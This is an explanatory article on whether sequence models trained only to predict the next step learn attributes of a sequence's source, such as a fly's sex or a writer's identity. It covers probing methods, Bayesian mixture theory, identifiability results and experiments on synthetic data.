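# Whether sequence models trained without labels learn attributes such as identity and sex, and how to check

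## What it means for a sequence model to learn an attribute of its source

A sequence model is a neural network that reads data in time order, such as the path of an animal, the movements of a pen or the sound of a voice. Researchers can train one without human annotation by having it predict each step from the steps before it. Some models trained this way encode facts about who or what produced the sequence that nobody supplied. In *Learning Recurrent Representations for Hierarchical Behavior Modeling*, Eyjolfsdottir, Branson and colleagues (2016) trained a network only to predict fruit flies' next movements, then found that its internal states for male and female flies fell in different regions.

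The network may have learned the sex of each fly, or only something correlated with sex, such as walking speed. If the males in that recording walked faster, a network that tracked only speed would also separate the sexes. To tell these possibilities apart, we first need to explain what the internal state is, then define some terms.

### Recurrent networks and next-step prediction

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, its weights, and a training procedure tunes them until the formula's outputs fit the data. A recurrent network applies one such formula over and over, once per time step. At step t it combines the current observation x_t (how fast a fly is walking and turning, for example) with a vector carried over from the step before:

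h_t = f(x_t, h_{t−1})

The vector h_t is the hidden state, and each number in it is the value of one hidden unit. The network receives each input x_t only once, so the hidden state has to hold anything it retains about the past. *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) describes a simple design in which each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the current input and all the hidden values from the previous step, then squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

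Next-step prediction supplies the training signal. After each step the network turns h_t into a probability for every possible next observation, and the recording shows what actually came next. The loss, which training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual outcome, summed over the sequence:

L = −Σ log p(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t)

If the network gives the fly's real next movement a probability of 0.5, that step adds 0.69 to the loss, while a probability of 0.05 adds 3.0. The right answer is always the next item in the recording, so nobody has to label the data.

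This kind of training favours memory wherever memory improves the prediction. Elman demonstrated this with a stream of 3,000 bits in which every third bit was 1 if the two random bits before it differed and 0 if they matched. The network received one bit at a time, so it could predict the third only if its hidden state still held the first when the second arrived. After 600 passes through the stream, its error fell at every third bit and stayed high on the random bits. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had already trained the same architecture on strings from an artificial grammar and found that the hidden states encoded prediction-relevant information about the entire path through the grammar so far. A fly's sex could be such information if males and females move differently enough for it to improve the prediction.

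Simple recurrent networks lose information quickly, because every step rewrites every unit. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, proposed a unit that controls its own rewriting, the gated recurrent unit or GRU. Each unit computes

h_t = z·h_{t−1} + (1 − z)·c_t

where c_t is a candidate for the new value and z, the update gate, is a number between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step from the current input and the previous state. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) compares the update gate to a valve that mixes hot and cold water. A second gate, the reset gate, sets how much of the previous state enters the candidate; when it is near 0, the candidate depends on the current input alone. The arithmetic makes long memory easy. With an update gate that stays at 0.98,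 a unit still holds 36 per cent of its starting value after 50 steps, whereas a gate at 0.5 leaves a thousandth after ten. Since every unit has its own gates, Cho and colleagues expected different units to settle on different time scales. One network could then hold something as lasting as sex alongside something as brief as a leg movement.

Engineers also stack recurrent layers, so that the first layer's hidden state at step t is the input to a second layer with its own state, and so on. Graves (2013), in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, stacked three layers of 400 LSTM units, an older gated type, to predict handwriting one pen movement at a time. In a version that also received the text to write, slant and letter size varied widely between samples but stayed roughly constant within each. When Graves gave the network a real person's pen strokes to start from, it continued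 in that person's style, more successfully for lines from the training data than for new ones. For this to work, the hidden state must retain some information about the style, but that information could be a few separate habits, such as slant, rather than a representation of the writer.

### What "without labels" does and does not exclude

Training without labels means that the loss uses no annotations such as "female" or "writer 12". People still make many decisions before training starts, and some of these directly affect what the network can learn.

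Researchers choose the model's input features. The 2016 fly network received eight motion features, measured in the fly's own frame of reference, and a coarse one-dimensional rendering of what the fly could see. In a successor study, *Modeling Fly Social Behavior with Agent-Centric Pose Forecasting* (2026), Eyjolfsdottir and Branson call such inputs "scientist-defined approximations" of the animal's senses, and note that any representation makes some information explicit and other information hard to recover. Their model is a transformer, which computes each prediction from a stored window of past steps instead of a carried state. When they replaced body-centred inputs and outputs with raw arena coordinates, simple classifiers that read fly type and behaviour from a middle layer did 32 per cent worse than in the most comparable body-centred version. The swap changed more than one component,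 so the figure does not isolate a single cause.

Researchers also choose how to divide the data into sequences. The 2016 networks were trained on sequences of 50 steps, each following one fly or one writer. This assumes that each sequence has a single source, and for the flies it relied on tracking software to keep 20 animals apart. Length also matters. Eyjolfsdottir and Branson got lower scores from the same kind of classifier after they shortened the model's window from 512 frames to 64.

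Graves normalised pen movements using the mean and spread of the whole training set, and did not standardise letter size or slant because that would have removed variation worth modelling. Eyjolfsdottir and colleagues normalised each writer's movements separately to cancel differences in writing speed, which requires knowing who wrote each line. Writer identity was therefore used before training began, even though it was never a training target. Here the step probably makes it harder for the network to identify the writer, because it removes an easy cue.

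The lack of labels also limits what "learn" can mean. Elman trained a network to predict the next word in 10,000 short sentences with a vocabulary of 29 words, each encoded as an arbitrary vector that contained no information about its grammar or meaning. The average hidden states for the words grouped into nouns and verbs, and the nouns into animate and inanimate. Yet Elman noted that "the content of the categories is not known to the network". Likewise, a fly model may sort flies into two groups that match the sexes, but the biologist who compares the groups with the records supplies their names. Elman also reports Tony Plate's warning that averaging over contexts can produce clusters like these without any learning, because words of one category tend to follow similar words.

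### Source, attribute and low-level feature

The source of a sequence is the animal, writer or speaker that produced it. An attribute is a property of the source that stays fixed throughout the sequence, such as identity, sex or genetic strain. A low-level feature is a quantity computable directly from a short stretch of input, such as velocity, stroke length, body length or the pitch of a voice.

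Two successive positions of a fly are enough to calculate its velocity, which may be quite different a moment later, whereas its sex shows only as a tendency across many movements, such as how often it extends one wing in courtship. Body length and pitch are harder to classify because a short stretch of the sequence is enough to measure them, yet they change little and can differ between the sexes. A network that encodes one of them may therefore be hard to distinguish from a network that encodes sex.

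Researchers often describe properties like sex as "high-level", a term that conflates several ideas. It can mean slow to change. *Autoencoding Slow Representations for Semi-supervised Data Efficient Regression* (2020) describes this as the slowness principle, the assumption that the factors behind a signal vary more slowly than the signal itself. In a video, for example, the contents of a scene change more slowly than the values of individual pixels. "High-level" can also mean abstract, or defined through simpler concepts. The review *Representation Learning* (2012) lists abstraction and slow change as separate assumptions about the world. In discussions of networks, "high-level" often means located in a late layer.

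One of these meanings can apply without the others. Body length, for example, hardly changes but is not abstract, and a bout of courtship, which is abstract, can be brief. Stable attributes also need not be concentrated in the last layer. *Neural Trajectory Analysis of Recurrent Neural Network In Handwriting Synthesis* (2018) examined a handwriting network with three recurrent layers and found that the second was important for maintaining a writing style, while differences between characters appeared mainly in the first and third. This is reasonable for a predictor, because the last layer has to produce the next pen movement and has no particular need to specialise in what stays the same.

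### Four claims

The statement that a network learned the sex of the flies could mean any of these:

1. Sex is recoverable from the input. The recorded movements of males and females differ enough for some method to tell them apart.
2. Sex is decodable from the hidden state by a simple classifier.
3. The hidden state encodes sex beyond what low-level features, such as speed and body length, explain.
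4. The network uses sex to predict the next movement.

The first claim concerns the data, so whether it is true doesn't depend on training a network. But the data limit what a network can learn. Alain and Bengio (2016) explain in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that processing never adds information about the input, so if the movements carry no trace of sex, no hidden state computed from them will either. Processing can, however, make information easier to read. Alain and Bengio give the example of a picture of a lion printed as hexadecimal code, which contains all the information in the image but wouldn't help a person recognize the lion in time to run away.

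To test the second claim, researchers mostly use a linear probe. They freeze the trained network, run sequences through it, collect the hidden states and use labelled examples to fit a linear classifier that predicts the property from those states. For two classes, such as male and female, the probe computes a weighted sum of the hidden units and predicts a class according to which side of a threshold the sum falls on. For a quantity such as speed, researchers use linear regression instead. Alain and Bengio liken probes to thermometers placed at different points in the network. A property is decodable if the probe predicts it on data not used to fit the probe. The technique is still used, on far larger models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe on layer 12 of the language model Llama-3-8B that distinguishes true statements from false ones with 94 per cent accuracy.

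For the third claim the obvious move is to compare two scores, one from a probe on the hidden state and one from a probe on low-level features alone. Subtraction can mislead, however. Imagine a hidden state that has discarded body length but retained habits of courtship. It might score below the low-level features and still contain something they lack. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, therefore give the baseline features B to both probes, and pair them with the hidden state h in one case and with zeros in the other:

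gain = Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

Perf is the probe's performance on test data, so the gain measures only what h adds to B. In the language network ELMo, the second recurrent layer outperformed the input layer at identifying parts of speech by 0.16 bits when measured by subtraction and 0.20 bits when measured by the conditional method. The test accounts only for the features in B, so a positive gain after accounting for speed and body length could still mean that the network encodes some third simple quantity missing from B.

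The fourth claim is about cause, and no probe score can establish it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains that researchers fit the probe after training and separately from the model, so its success shows a correlation but not whether the model uses the property in its own predictions. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, argue that in both brains and machines, an internal state can carry relevant information in an easily decoded format and still have no effect on behaviour. Evidence of use has to come from intervention. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a demanding test, in which replacing a model's activations with ones that carry a property should predictably make the model process its input as if it had that property. In the fly case, replacing whatever marks sex in the model's hidden state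 for a female with its male counterpart should make the predicted movements more like a male's.

The claims require progressively stronger evidence, but a later claim can be true when an earlier one is false. A network might use sex in a form that no linear probe can read, so the fourth claim would be true and the second false. It might also rely on body length as a stand-in for sex. Changing the part of the hidden state that encodes length would then shift its predictions towards those for the other sex, even though the network encoded nothing about sex beyond length.

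## Theory: when predicting the next step requires knowing the source

A network trained to predict movements benefits from encoding the mover's identity only if individuals move differently in ways that help the prediction. We can state this condition exactly using probability theory and, in simple cases, calculate how much the prediction improves.

### The best prediction is an average over sources

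Suppose a training set pools recordings of many flies. Each sequence comes from one source s, which turns up with probability P(s), and the network sees the sequence but not s. Its average loss is lowest when the probability it gives to each possible next step matches how often that step follows the same past in the pooled data. Dividing those cases up by source gives

P(next | past) = Σ_s P(s | past) · P(next | past, s)

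Here P(next | past, s) is the probability of the next step given the sequence so far, if s is the source, and P(s | past) is the probability that s is the source, given the sequence so far. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses "belief state" for a probability distribution of this kind, over the hidden state of whatever generates the data. After each step, an ideal predictor updates its belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies its probability for each source by the probability of the observed step under that source, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

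*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows that a network with memory learns the weighted average above when it is trained to minimise log loss over pooled sequences. The loss depends on the sequence and not on s, so the network can infer the source only from earlier steps. The result assumes plentiful data, a network that can represent the ideal predictor, and training that reaches the minimum loss. Shai and colleagues have found beliefs much like these in transformers trained on artificial data, and *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) extends their experiment.

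The hidden state has to contain enough information to compute the average. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (Zhang, Li and Griffiths, 2024) calls a summary of the past "predictive sufficient" if replacing the whole past with the summary leaves the prediction unchanged. When each step is an independent draw from one of a fixed set of sources, the belief over sources is sufficient and the network can discard everything else. In real movement, each step also depends on the steps just before it, so the state must also include the fly's recent motion.

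A recurrent network also has to retain things it does not need immediately. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) point out that two pasts can lead to the same forecast for the next step but different forecasts later, so a network that merged them would eventually predict worse. For instance, two writers might finish a letter the same way but start the next one differently. Two pasts are interchangeable only if they give the same probabilities for the entire future. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield call a group of interchangeable pasts a causal state.

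### What an ideal predictor can ignore

If two flies behave alike in every situation, a belief about which one is moving never affects the forecast, so an ideal predictor can drop it. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) proves, for next-token prediction, that discarding information with no effect on the forecast does not raise the loss, while merging pasts that have different forecasts always does.

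The same reasoning applies to attributes. Suppose male and female flies move differently only because females are larger. Once the network encodes body size, sex adds nothing:

P(next | past, size, sex) = P(next | past, size)

Encoding sex itself therefore improves a network's predictions only if sex still affects movement among flies that match in size and in every other low-level feature the network encodes. Similarly, if all males share one set of habits and all females another, the network can predict just as well by tracking sex alone as by tracking identity. If each fly has its own habits, an ideal predictor tracks the probability that the fly is each individual, and the probability that it is male is the sum of these probabilities over all the males.

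An actual network may still encode information it does not need for prediction. Ortega and colleagues note that the training objective does not enforce the smallest sufficient memory, and that runs from different random starting weights can produce different memory representations. So a probe that finds sex in a hidden state does not show that sex helped the prediction.

The s in the formula can also be something other than an animal. *Deep de Finetti* (2023) applies de Finetti's theorem to language models. By this theorem, if reordering the steps of a sequence doesn't change its probability, the steps behave like independent draws given a hidden parameter. The parameter stands for whatever makes one sequence differ from another, which could be the fly, the temperature of the room or the camera.

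### A worked example

Take two types of fly, equally common in the data. At each step a fly turns left or right, regardless of what it did before. Type A turns left with probability 0.6 and type B with probability 0.5. The best forecast is then

P(left | past) = 0.5 + 0.1 · P(A | past)

which starts at 0.55. Each left turn multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each right turn multiplies them by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. In natural logarithms, a left turn adds 0.182 and a right turn subtracts 0.223. If the fly really is type A, the average change per step is

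0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 ≈ 0.02 nats

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The evidence builds up slowly:

| Steps observed | Average evidence for A (nats) | Belief in A at that level of evidence | Share of type A flies whose turns favour B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 55% | 37% |
| 50 | 1.0 | 73% | 23% |
| 150 | 3.0 | 95% | 11% |
| 300 | 6.0 | 99.8% | 4% |

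Because individual sequences vary so much, even an ideal predictor would often lean towards the wrong type after 50 steps.

Using the source reduces the network's loss only slightly. If the network always predicts 0.55 regardless of the source, its average loss is 0.688 nats per step. If it were given the source from the start, its loss would be 0.683, a reduction of about 0.005 nats, or less than 1 per cent.

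The network can't capture all of even this small gain, because it has to infer the source. Over 50 steps, a predictor that ignores the source loses 0.25 nats more than one that knows it from the start, and a predictor that infers the source loses about 0.20 nats more. Inference therefore reduces the loss by only 0.05 nats over the whole sequence, or 0.001 per step. It helps more over longer sequences, because the extra loss from having to infer the source has an upper limit. According to *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), the ideal mixture loses at most log(1/P(s)) more than a predictor that knew the source was s, over a sequence of any length. With two equally common types, this limit is 0.69 nats. Over 500 steps, ignoring the source adds 2.5 nats of loss, so tracking it reduces the loss by at least 1.8. This may partly explain why Eyjolfsdottir and Branson's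 classifiers did worse when they shortened their model's window, although a short window also contains less evidence about the fly.

The incentive to encode an attribute can thus exist but be very weak. It grows roughly with the square of the difference between the sources. If type A turned left with probability 0.9, knowing the type would cut the loss by 17 per cent, and the average evidence would reach the 95 per cent level in eight steps. Small differences also add up, so with ten independent habits, each differing as much as left turns in the original example, the belief would reach 95 per cent after about 15 steps. But the network would have ten things to predict at each step, so the saving would still be less than 1 per cent of the total loss. An attribute can therefore be easy to infer from the data and still contribute little to prediction. The incentive is probably even weaker in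 real recordings, because a fly's velocity at one moment mostly determines its velocity at the next, and the source only helps predict what remains.

At the other extreme, a single step can identify the source. Riechers and colleagues built sequences of filler words in which the name after "Mr." was always Dursley in one kind of text and always Wonka in the other. The first occurrence of the name revealed the kind of text and made every later occurrence predictable. Both transformers and a gated recurrent network learned to use the first occurrence to predict the later ones.

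The turning example also shows that a source can be hard to separate from a low-level feature. The evidence for A is a weighted sum of two counts, left turns and right turns. A network that only keeps these counts therefore has all the information about the fly's type, and a linear probe could read the log odds from its hidden state. A baseline that uses the average turning rate would do just as well.

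The two accounts imply different forecasts for unusual data. A network that has learned that there are two types should never forecast a left turn with probability above 0.6, even for a fly that has turned left 80 times in 100, whereas one that uses the running average would forecast about 0.8. The running average is close to optimal if the flies' tendencies vary continuously. For example, for coins whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, Ortega and colleagues give the ideal forecast of heads as (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). Whether a good predictor should represent discrete types therefore depends on the population in the training data.

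### Slowness

A different argument for why models might learn attributes starts from the slowness principle. If the source stays the same while the signal changes, a method that extracts whatever changes most slowly might find the source. Wiskott (2003) traces this approach to work in the early 1990s and a description by Hinton in 1989.

Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002), in *Slow Feature Analysis*, turned it into an algorithm. It expands the input into many nonlinear combinations, such as products of pairs of measurements, then searches for the combination y that minimises

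⟨(dy/dt)²⟩

the average squared rate of change. Each y must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which rules out the trivial solution of a constant. The algorithm then looks for the next slowest feature that is uncorrelated with those already found, and so on. Wiskott and Sejnowski describe the result as a set of features ordered by their degree of invariance.

In recordings of many flies, a feature equal to +1 for every male and −1 for every female would never change within a sequence but would vary across the data set, so no feature could be slower. In a recording of a single fly, sex is constant, so the variance condition excludes it.

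However, a feature equal to +1 for one camera and −1 for the other would score exactly as well, as would one that marked the recording session or the microphone. Slowness alone cannot distinguish the animal from the equipment. Wiskott and Sejnowski found that the same network could learn to disregard an object's position, size, rotation or contrast, depending only on the training stimulus, so the choice of data determines what the method treats as constant.

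Selecting for slowness also favours attributes that can be detected at once, because the algorithm computes each feature from the input at a given moment, or from a short window if the researcher supplies one. Such a window is enough to measure body length or pitch, but not courtship habits. The slowest features in a recording may well be the low-level ones that researchers want to rule out.

Contrastive learning uses the same regularity. The network learns to distinguish pairs of moments that occurred close together from mismatched pairs. If the mismatched moments come from different recordings, anything that stays constant within a recording helps, including the speaker's identity and the hum of the microphone. If they come from elsewhere in the same recording, these constants don't help, because both moments in every pair share them. A contrastive model may therefore encode or discard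 the speaker's identity depending on how its designers chose the mismatched pairs.

Next-step prediction is more selective, since it favours learning a constant property only if that property improves the forecast. Differences in equipment can also improve it. If one camera measures position less precisely than another, the next position it records is harder to predict, and a network can lower its loss by spreading its probability more widely for that camera. Knowing the camera could easily improve the forecast more than knowing the fly's sex, which might help only a little.

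### What unlabelled data cannot determine

Even if a network captures every regularity in the data, its hidden state might be a scrambled version of the properties that interest us. This is a problem of identifiability. A hidden quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data determines it, up to a specified class of harmless changes such as rescaling.

The standard setting is nonlinear independent component analysis, or nonlinear ICA. Several statistically independent hidden signals z pass through an unknown invertible function f to produce the observations, x = f(z), and the goal is to recover z from x. This is possible when f is linear and the signals are not Gaussian. When f is nonlinear, it is generally impossible without further assumptions. *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) cites Hyvärinen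 and Pajunen (1999) for this result and limits it with the phrase "at least without temporal structure", an exception that matters for sequences.

A rotation shows the problem. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, describing, say, how vigorously a fly walks and how sharply it turns. Define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

These are the same two numbers in coordinates rotated by 45 degrees. They are also independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. If a function f turns z into the observed data, then a function that undoes the rotation and then applies f turns u into the same data. No number of observations can reveal whether the fly's "real" properties are z₁ and z₂ or the mixtures u₁ and u₂.

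Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general version in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A representation is disentangled if changing one underlying factor changes only one of its components. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, they proved that infinitely many invertible functions leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one. A method given only the observations cannot distinguish the old variables from the new ones, so its representation must be entangled with respect to at least one of the two sets. This holds even for distributions that rotation changes, such as uniform ones, because one can stretch each of two uniform variables into a Gaussian, rotate the pair, then reverse the stretching.

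Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets, using six methods designed to produce disentangled representations. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels.

The theorem rules out only a guarantee, from the observations alone, that a network will arrange the factors the way people want. The functions it concerns are invertible, so they lose no information, and a network could encode every factor completely without contradicting the theorem. The theorem also covers continuous, independent factors, whereas sex takes two values and correlates with body size. And it leaves open whether particular networks, trained on particular data, tend towards the desired arrangement. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) makes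 this point about real data, whose structure may lead a model to favour some solutions over others.

### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

Hyvärinen and Morioka use changes over time to separate the hidden signals mixed in a recording. Their method, time-contrastive learning, cuts the recording into segments and trains a network to classify each data point by its segment, so the only labels are the segment numbers. They assume that the hidden signals are independent, that a smooth invertible function mixes them, and that the distribution of each signal, for example its variance, changes from segment to segment in a sufficiently different way from the others. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the last hidden layer then equals a fixed function of each signal, such as its square or absolute value, up to an invertible linear map that ordinary linear ICA can undo.

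The rotation example shows why changing variances help. If the variance of z₁ is 4 in a later segment while that of z₂ stays at 1, the mixtures u₁ and u₂ have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. They are therefore no longer independent, which shows that they are mixtures.

This guarantee does not directly cover fixed attributes, because the method recovers signals that vary from moment to moment. If each segment came from a different fly, the fly's sex would affect how those signals were distributed within the segment, and that information would end up in the classifier's weights for the segment instead of in the hidden layer. If all the segments came from one fly, its sex would not contribute to the differences between them.

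A result closer to next-step prediction comes from Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*. They model text as the product of hidden discrete concepts c, which generate both the context x and the next token y. The best prediction is then a sum over concepts of P(c | x) · P(y | c), which is the mixture formula again. Under certain conditions, the representation f(x) that a trained network uses for its prediction is approximately

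f(x) ≈ A · [log P(c = c_i | x)]_i + b

The bracket lists the log probability of every possible combination of concepts, A is a matrix, and b is a constant vector. If the concept is the type of fly, the formula explains why a linear probe might be able to read it. The formula also agrees with the earlier argument about what a network can ignore. If there is only one concept and it is equally likely whichever token comes next, every entry of A is zero and the representation contains no information about the concept.

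These conditions are hard to meet for an attribute like sex. The context and next token together must almost determine the concept, whereas in the turning example an ideal predictor is still quite uncertain after 50 steps. Another condition limits how much the next token can shift the probabilities of the concepts. Both conditions could hold if each step gave weak evidence and the whole context gave near certainty, but only in long sequences. There must also be at least one more possible token than the representation has dimensions. Language models meet this requirement easily, but a model that predicts only left or right would fail it if its hidden state had more than one unit.

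Liu and colleagues tested their theory in simulations, where linear classifiers recovered the hidden concepts more accurately as the number of observed variables grew. They also tested the language models Llama 2 and Pythia on 27 pairs of texts that each differed in one concept. The differences between the paired texts' representations aligned much more closely with the weights of linear classifiers for the same concepts than with those for other concepts. This supports the theory only modestly, because some agreement was expected when the differences and the classifiers came from the same pairs.

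Other results rest on different assumptions. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) assumes, for exact recovery, that the context leaves no uncertainty about the concepts. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) shows that if a model predicts its own future representations with Gaussian errors, the learned representation matches the true hidden variables up to a linear map and a shift. *All or None* (2024) uses no hidden variables and determines which linear regularities must be common to all models that make the same predictions.

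All of these guarantees describe an ideal optimum, and they can fail for models that fall slightly short of it. Two models with identical predictions and sufficiently varied outputs are known to have representations related by an invertible linear map. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that almost identical predictions don't guarantee this. Its construction rearranges clusters of representations together with the output weights applied to them. The predictions can become arbitrarily similar while no linear map relates the two sets of representations. The paper reports a similar effect in image classifiers that performed about equally well, although wider networks learned more similar representations in experiments on synthetic data.

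For weak attributes, a low loss is by itself poor evidence that a network encodes the source. In the turning example, a network that ignored the source would still be within 1 per cent of the lowest possible loss.

### Present, readable, or in a single unit

These results mostly concern information that a linear map can recover. They give much less reason to expect a single hidden unit to represent sex or identity. In the rotation example, (u₁ + u₂)/√2 equals the fly's vigour, although neither u₁ nor u₂ does. A linear probe given both units would recover vigour exactly, but someone who inspected the units one at a time would find only mixtures.

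Hong shows that the output layer does not favor representing sex in one unit over spreading it across hundreds. Multiplying the hidden vector by any invertible matrix G and the output weights by the inverse of G leaves the predictions, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

Information can also be present in a form that no linear probe can decode well. Suppose two hidden units each take the values +1 and −1 equally often, with matching signs for males and opposite signs for females. Together they determine sex completely, but neither alone carries any information about it. If all four combinations are equally common, a linear probe can classify at most three quarters of the flies correctly, while a small nonlinear classifier would classify them all correctly.

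The architecture may still favour single units. Hong's argument concerns the vector that the output layer receives, but inside a gated recurrent network each unit has its own gate, so rotating the hidden state would change how the network retains information. A unit whose update gate stays near 1 could easily store something that never changes during a sequence. Experiments are needed to test whether trained networks use units this way.

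## Tests on artificial data whose source is known

A researcher who writes the program that generates the data knows the source of every sequence, and can calculate the probability an ideal predictor would assign to each possible source after each step. This provides a correct answer to compare with a network's hidden state, which recordings of animals don't. In the turning example, the evidence after 50 steps favours the wrong type for nearly a quarter of the flies, so a probe that identified only three quarters of them correctly could be reading a perfect network. With real flies, we couldn't tell whether the errors came from the network, the probe or the flies' behaviour. Eyjolfsdottir and colleagues included a synthetic fly in their 2016 experiments, but most evidence of this kind comes from more abstract data.

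### A slow and a fast hidden variable

*Reverse-engineering Recurrent Neural Network solutions to a hierarchical inference task for mice* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2020) studies a task that the International Brain Laboratory uses with mice. On each trial a stimulus appears on the left or right, sometimes very faintly, and the mouse must report the side. Trials come in blocks of 20 to 100. Within a block the stimulus appears on a favoured side 80 per cent of the time, and the favoured side switches without warning when the next block begins. The task therefore has two hidden variables. The side of the current stimulus can change on every trial, while the favoured side lasts for tens of trials, which makes it the closer analogue of an animal's sex.

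The network had 50 hidden units. At each time step it received two noisy numbers, one for each side, and a third that signalled reward or error. Its input did not include a label for the favoured side.

Schaeffer and colleagues compared the network with two Bayesian calculations that used the exact rules of the task. The first performed the task independently, while the second received the same observations as the network, for as long as the network took to respond. The network was slightly less accurate than the first, partly because it responded too early when the stimulus was weak, and nearly as accurate as the second. It did better than chance even when there was no stimulus, which requires information about the favoured side.

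Two dimensions accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the network's 50 hidden units, and a linear classifier identified the favoured side almost as accurately from those two dimensions as from all 50 units (82.5 against 82.6 per cent). Averaged over trials and rescaled, the network's position along the direction for the favoured side closely followed the ideal belief. On individual trials it fluctuated more than the ideal belief, because a single stimulus on the right moved it too far to the right. The directions for the two variables were 73 degrees apart instead of 90, and the network had to update both at once, so evidence about the current trial also shifted the slower-changing belief about the favoured side. A probe for a lasting attribute could likewise pick up some of what an animal is doing at that moment.

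The researchers then trained a network of only two units to reproduce the original's movement along these two directions. It performed the task slightly better than the original, with 86.9 per cent accuracy against 85.5. Its weights separate the time scales: one observation moves the fast unit about five times as far as the slow one, and the slow unit passes on 84 per cent of its own value to the next step. Because the units reinforce each other, one combination of them retains more than 97 per cent of its value at each step when the values are small. A two-unit network trained directly on the task never learned to recognise the blocks, even with four times as many training steps. Two units are evidently enough to store the belief, so the difficulty was in finding the solution by training directly on the task.

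Schaeffer and colleagues trained their networks to give correct answers rather than to predict the next input, so the result bears only indirectly on learning without labels. But it shows that a recurrent network can learn to estimate an unlabeled, slowly changing variable, provided the estimate improves its performance on something else.

### Beliefs in networks trained only to predict

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested prediction on data from hidden Markov models, programs that move at random between hidden states and emit a visible symbol at each move. The main example, Mess3, has three states and three symbols, A, B and C. At each step the program stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the symbol for the state it is now in with probability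 0.85, and each of the other two symbols with probability 0.075.

An ideal observer starts by giving each of the three states a probability of one third. If the first symbol is A, the probability of state A rises to 85 per cent. A second A would raise it to 97 per cent, while a B would change the probabilities to 36 per cent for A, 59 for B and 5 for C. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, we can plot each belief as a point in a triangle. The beliefs that the observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, and a network is unlikely to match this pattern by accident.

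The transformer in this experiment saw only the symbols and learned to predict the next one. Afterwards the researchers recorded its final hidden state a for each possible input, calculated the ideal belief b, and used linear regression to find the matrix W and vector c that gave the best fit to

b ≈ Wa + c

The fractal appeared in a two-dimensional slice of the 64-dimensional hidden state. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, or a typical error of two percentage points. A regression fitted on a fifth of the inputs had a similar error on the rest. With the beliefs shuffled among the inputs, the regression mapped every input to the centre of the triangle, so the pattern was not a product of fitting many dimensions to a chosen shape.

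A second process produced the same kind of bit stream that Elman had used, in which two random bits are followed by a bit that depends on whether they match. Many different beliefs imply the same forecast for the next bit, but the transformer still represented them differently. Distances between its representations agreed closely with distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where R² is the share of variation that a fit explains) and much less with distances between next-bit forecasts (R² = 0.31). The regression recovered the full set of beliefs only when it received all the layers together, so someone who probed one layer at a time might have concluded that the network had not learned them.

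In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) found similar belief geometry in transformers and recurrent networks (LSTMs, GRUs and simple RNNs), but not in networks with random weights. For the transformers and LSTMs, the similarities between pairs of beliefs matched the ideal ones with R² between 0.99 and 1.00.

These results do not establish that a network updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and Shai, Marzen and colleagues state that they did not test this. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) suggests that a network may use a simpler method. It found that a small transformer trained on data from a hidden Markov model almost exactly matched a formula that uses only the last eight symbols. Using only recent symbols works well when the hidden state keeps changing, because old symbols soon become irrelevant.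 It would work much less well for a fixed attribute with weak cues, where every step adds evidence.

### Fixed sources and several hidden variables

Shai, Marzen and colleagues describe the different users of a language model as separate components of its training data, which would make each user a fixed source, but their experiments did not include a mixture of fixed sources. Riechers and colleagues tested such a mixture by training transformers on sequences of coin flips. Each sequence came from one coin, drawn from a bag of coins with different biases. The loss fell along the sequence just as the theory predicted for an ideal observer. With many coins, the loss after ℓ flips is about 1/(2ℓ) nats higher than it would be for someone who knows the coin, or 0.005 nats higher after 100 flips. When the coin was fair, the loss rose at first, because the first few flips made a biased coin seem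 more likely.

The networks therefore used earlier flips to predict later ones, much as the theory of mixtures requires. But the experiment measured loss, not hidden states, and as in the turning example, a network could predict equally well from a simple count or a belief about the source. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) addresses this ambiguity in transformers trained on many Markov chains by fitting one linear decoder for the chain's identity and another for the frequencies of symbol pairs. According to the paper, however, a representation optimised for either may contain much of the information needed for the other.

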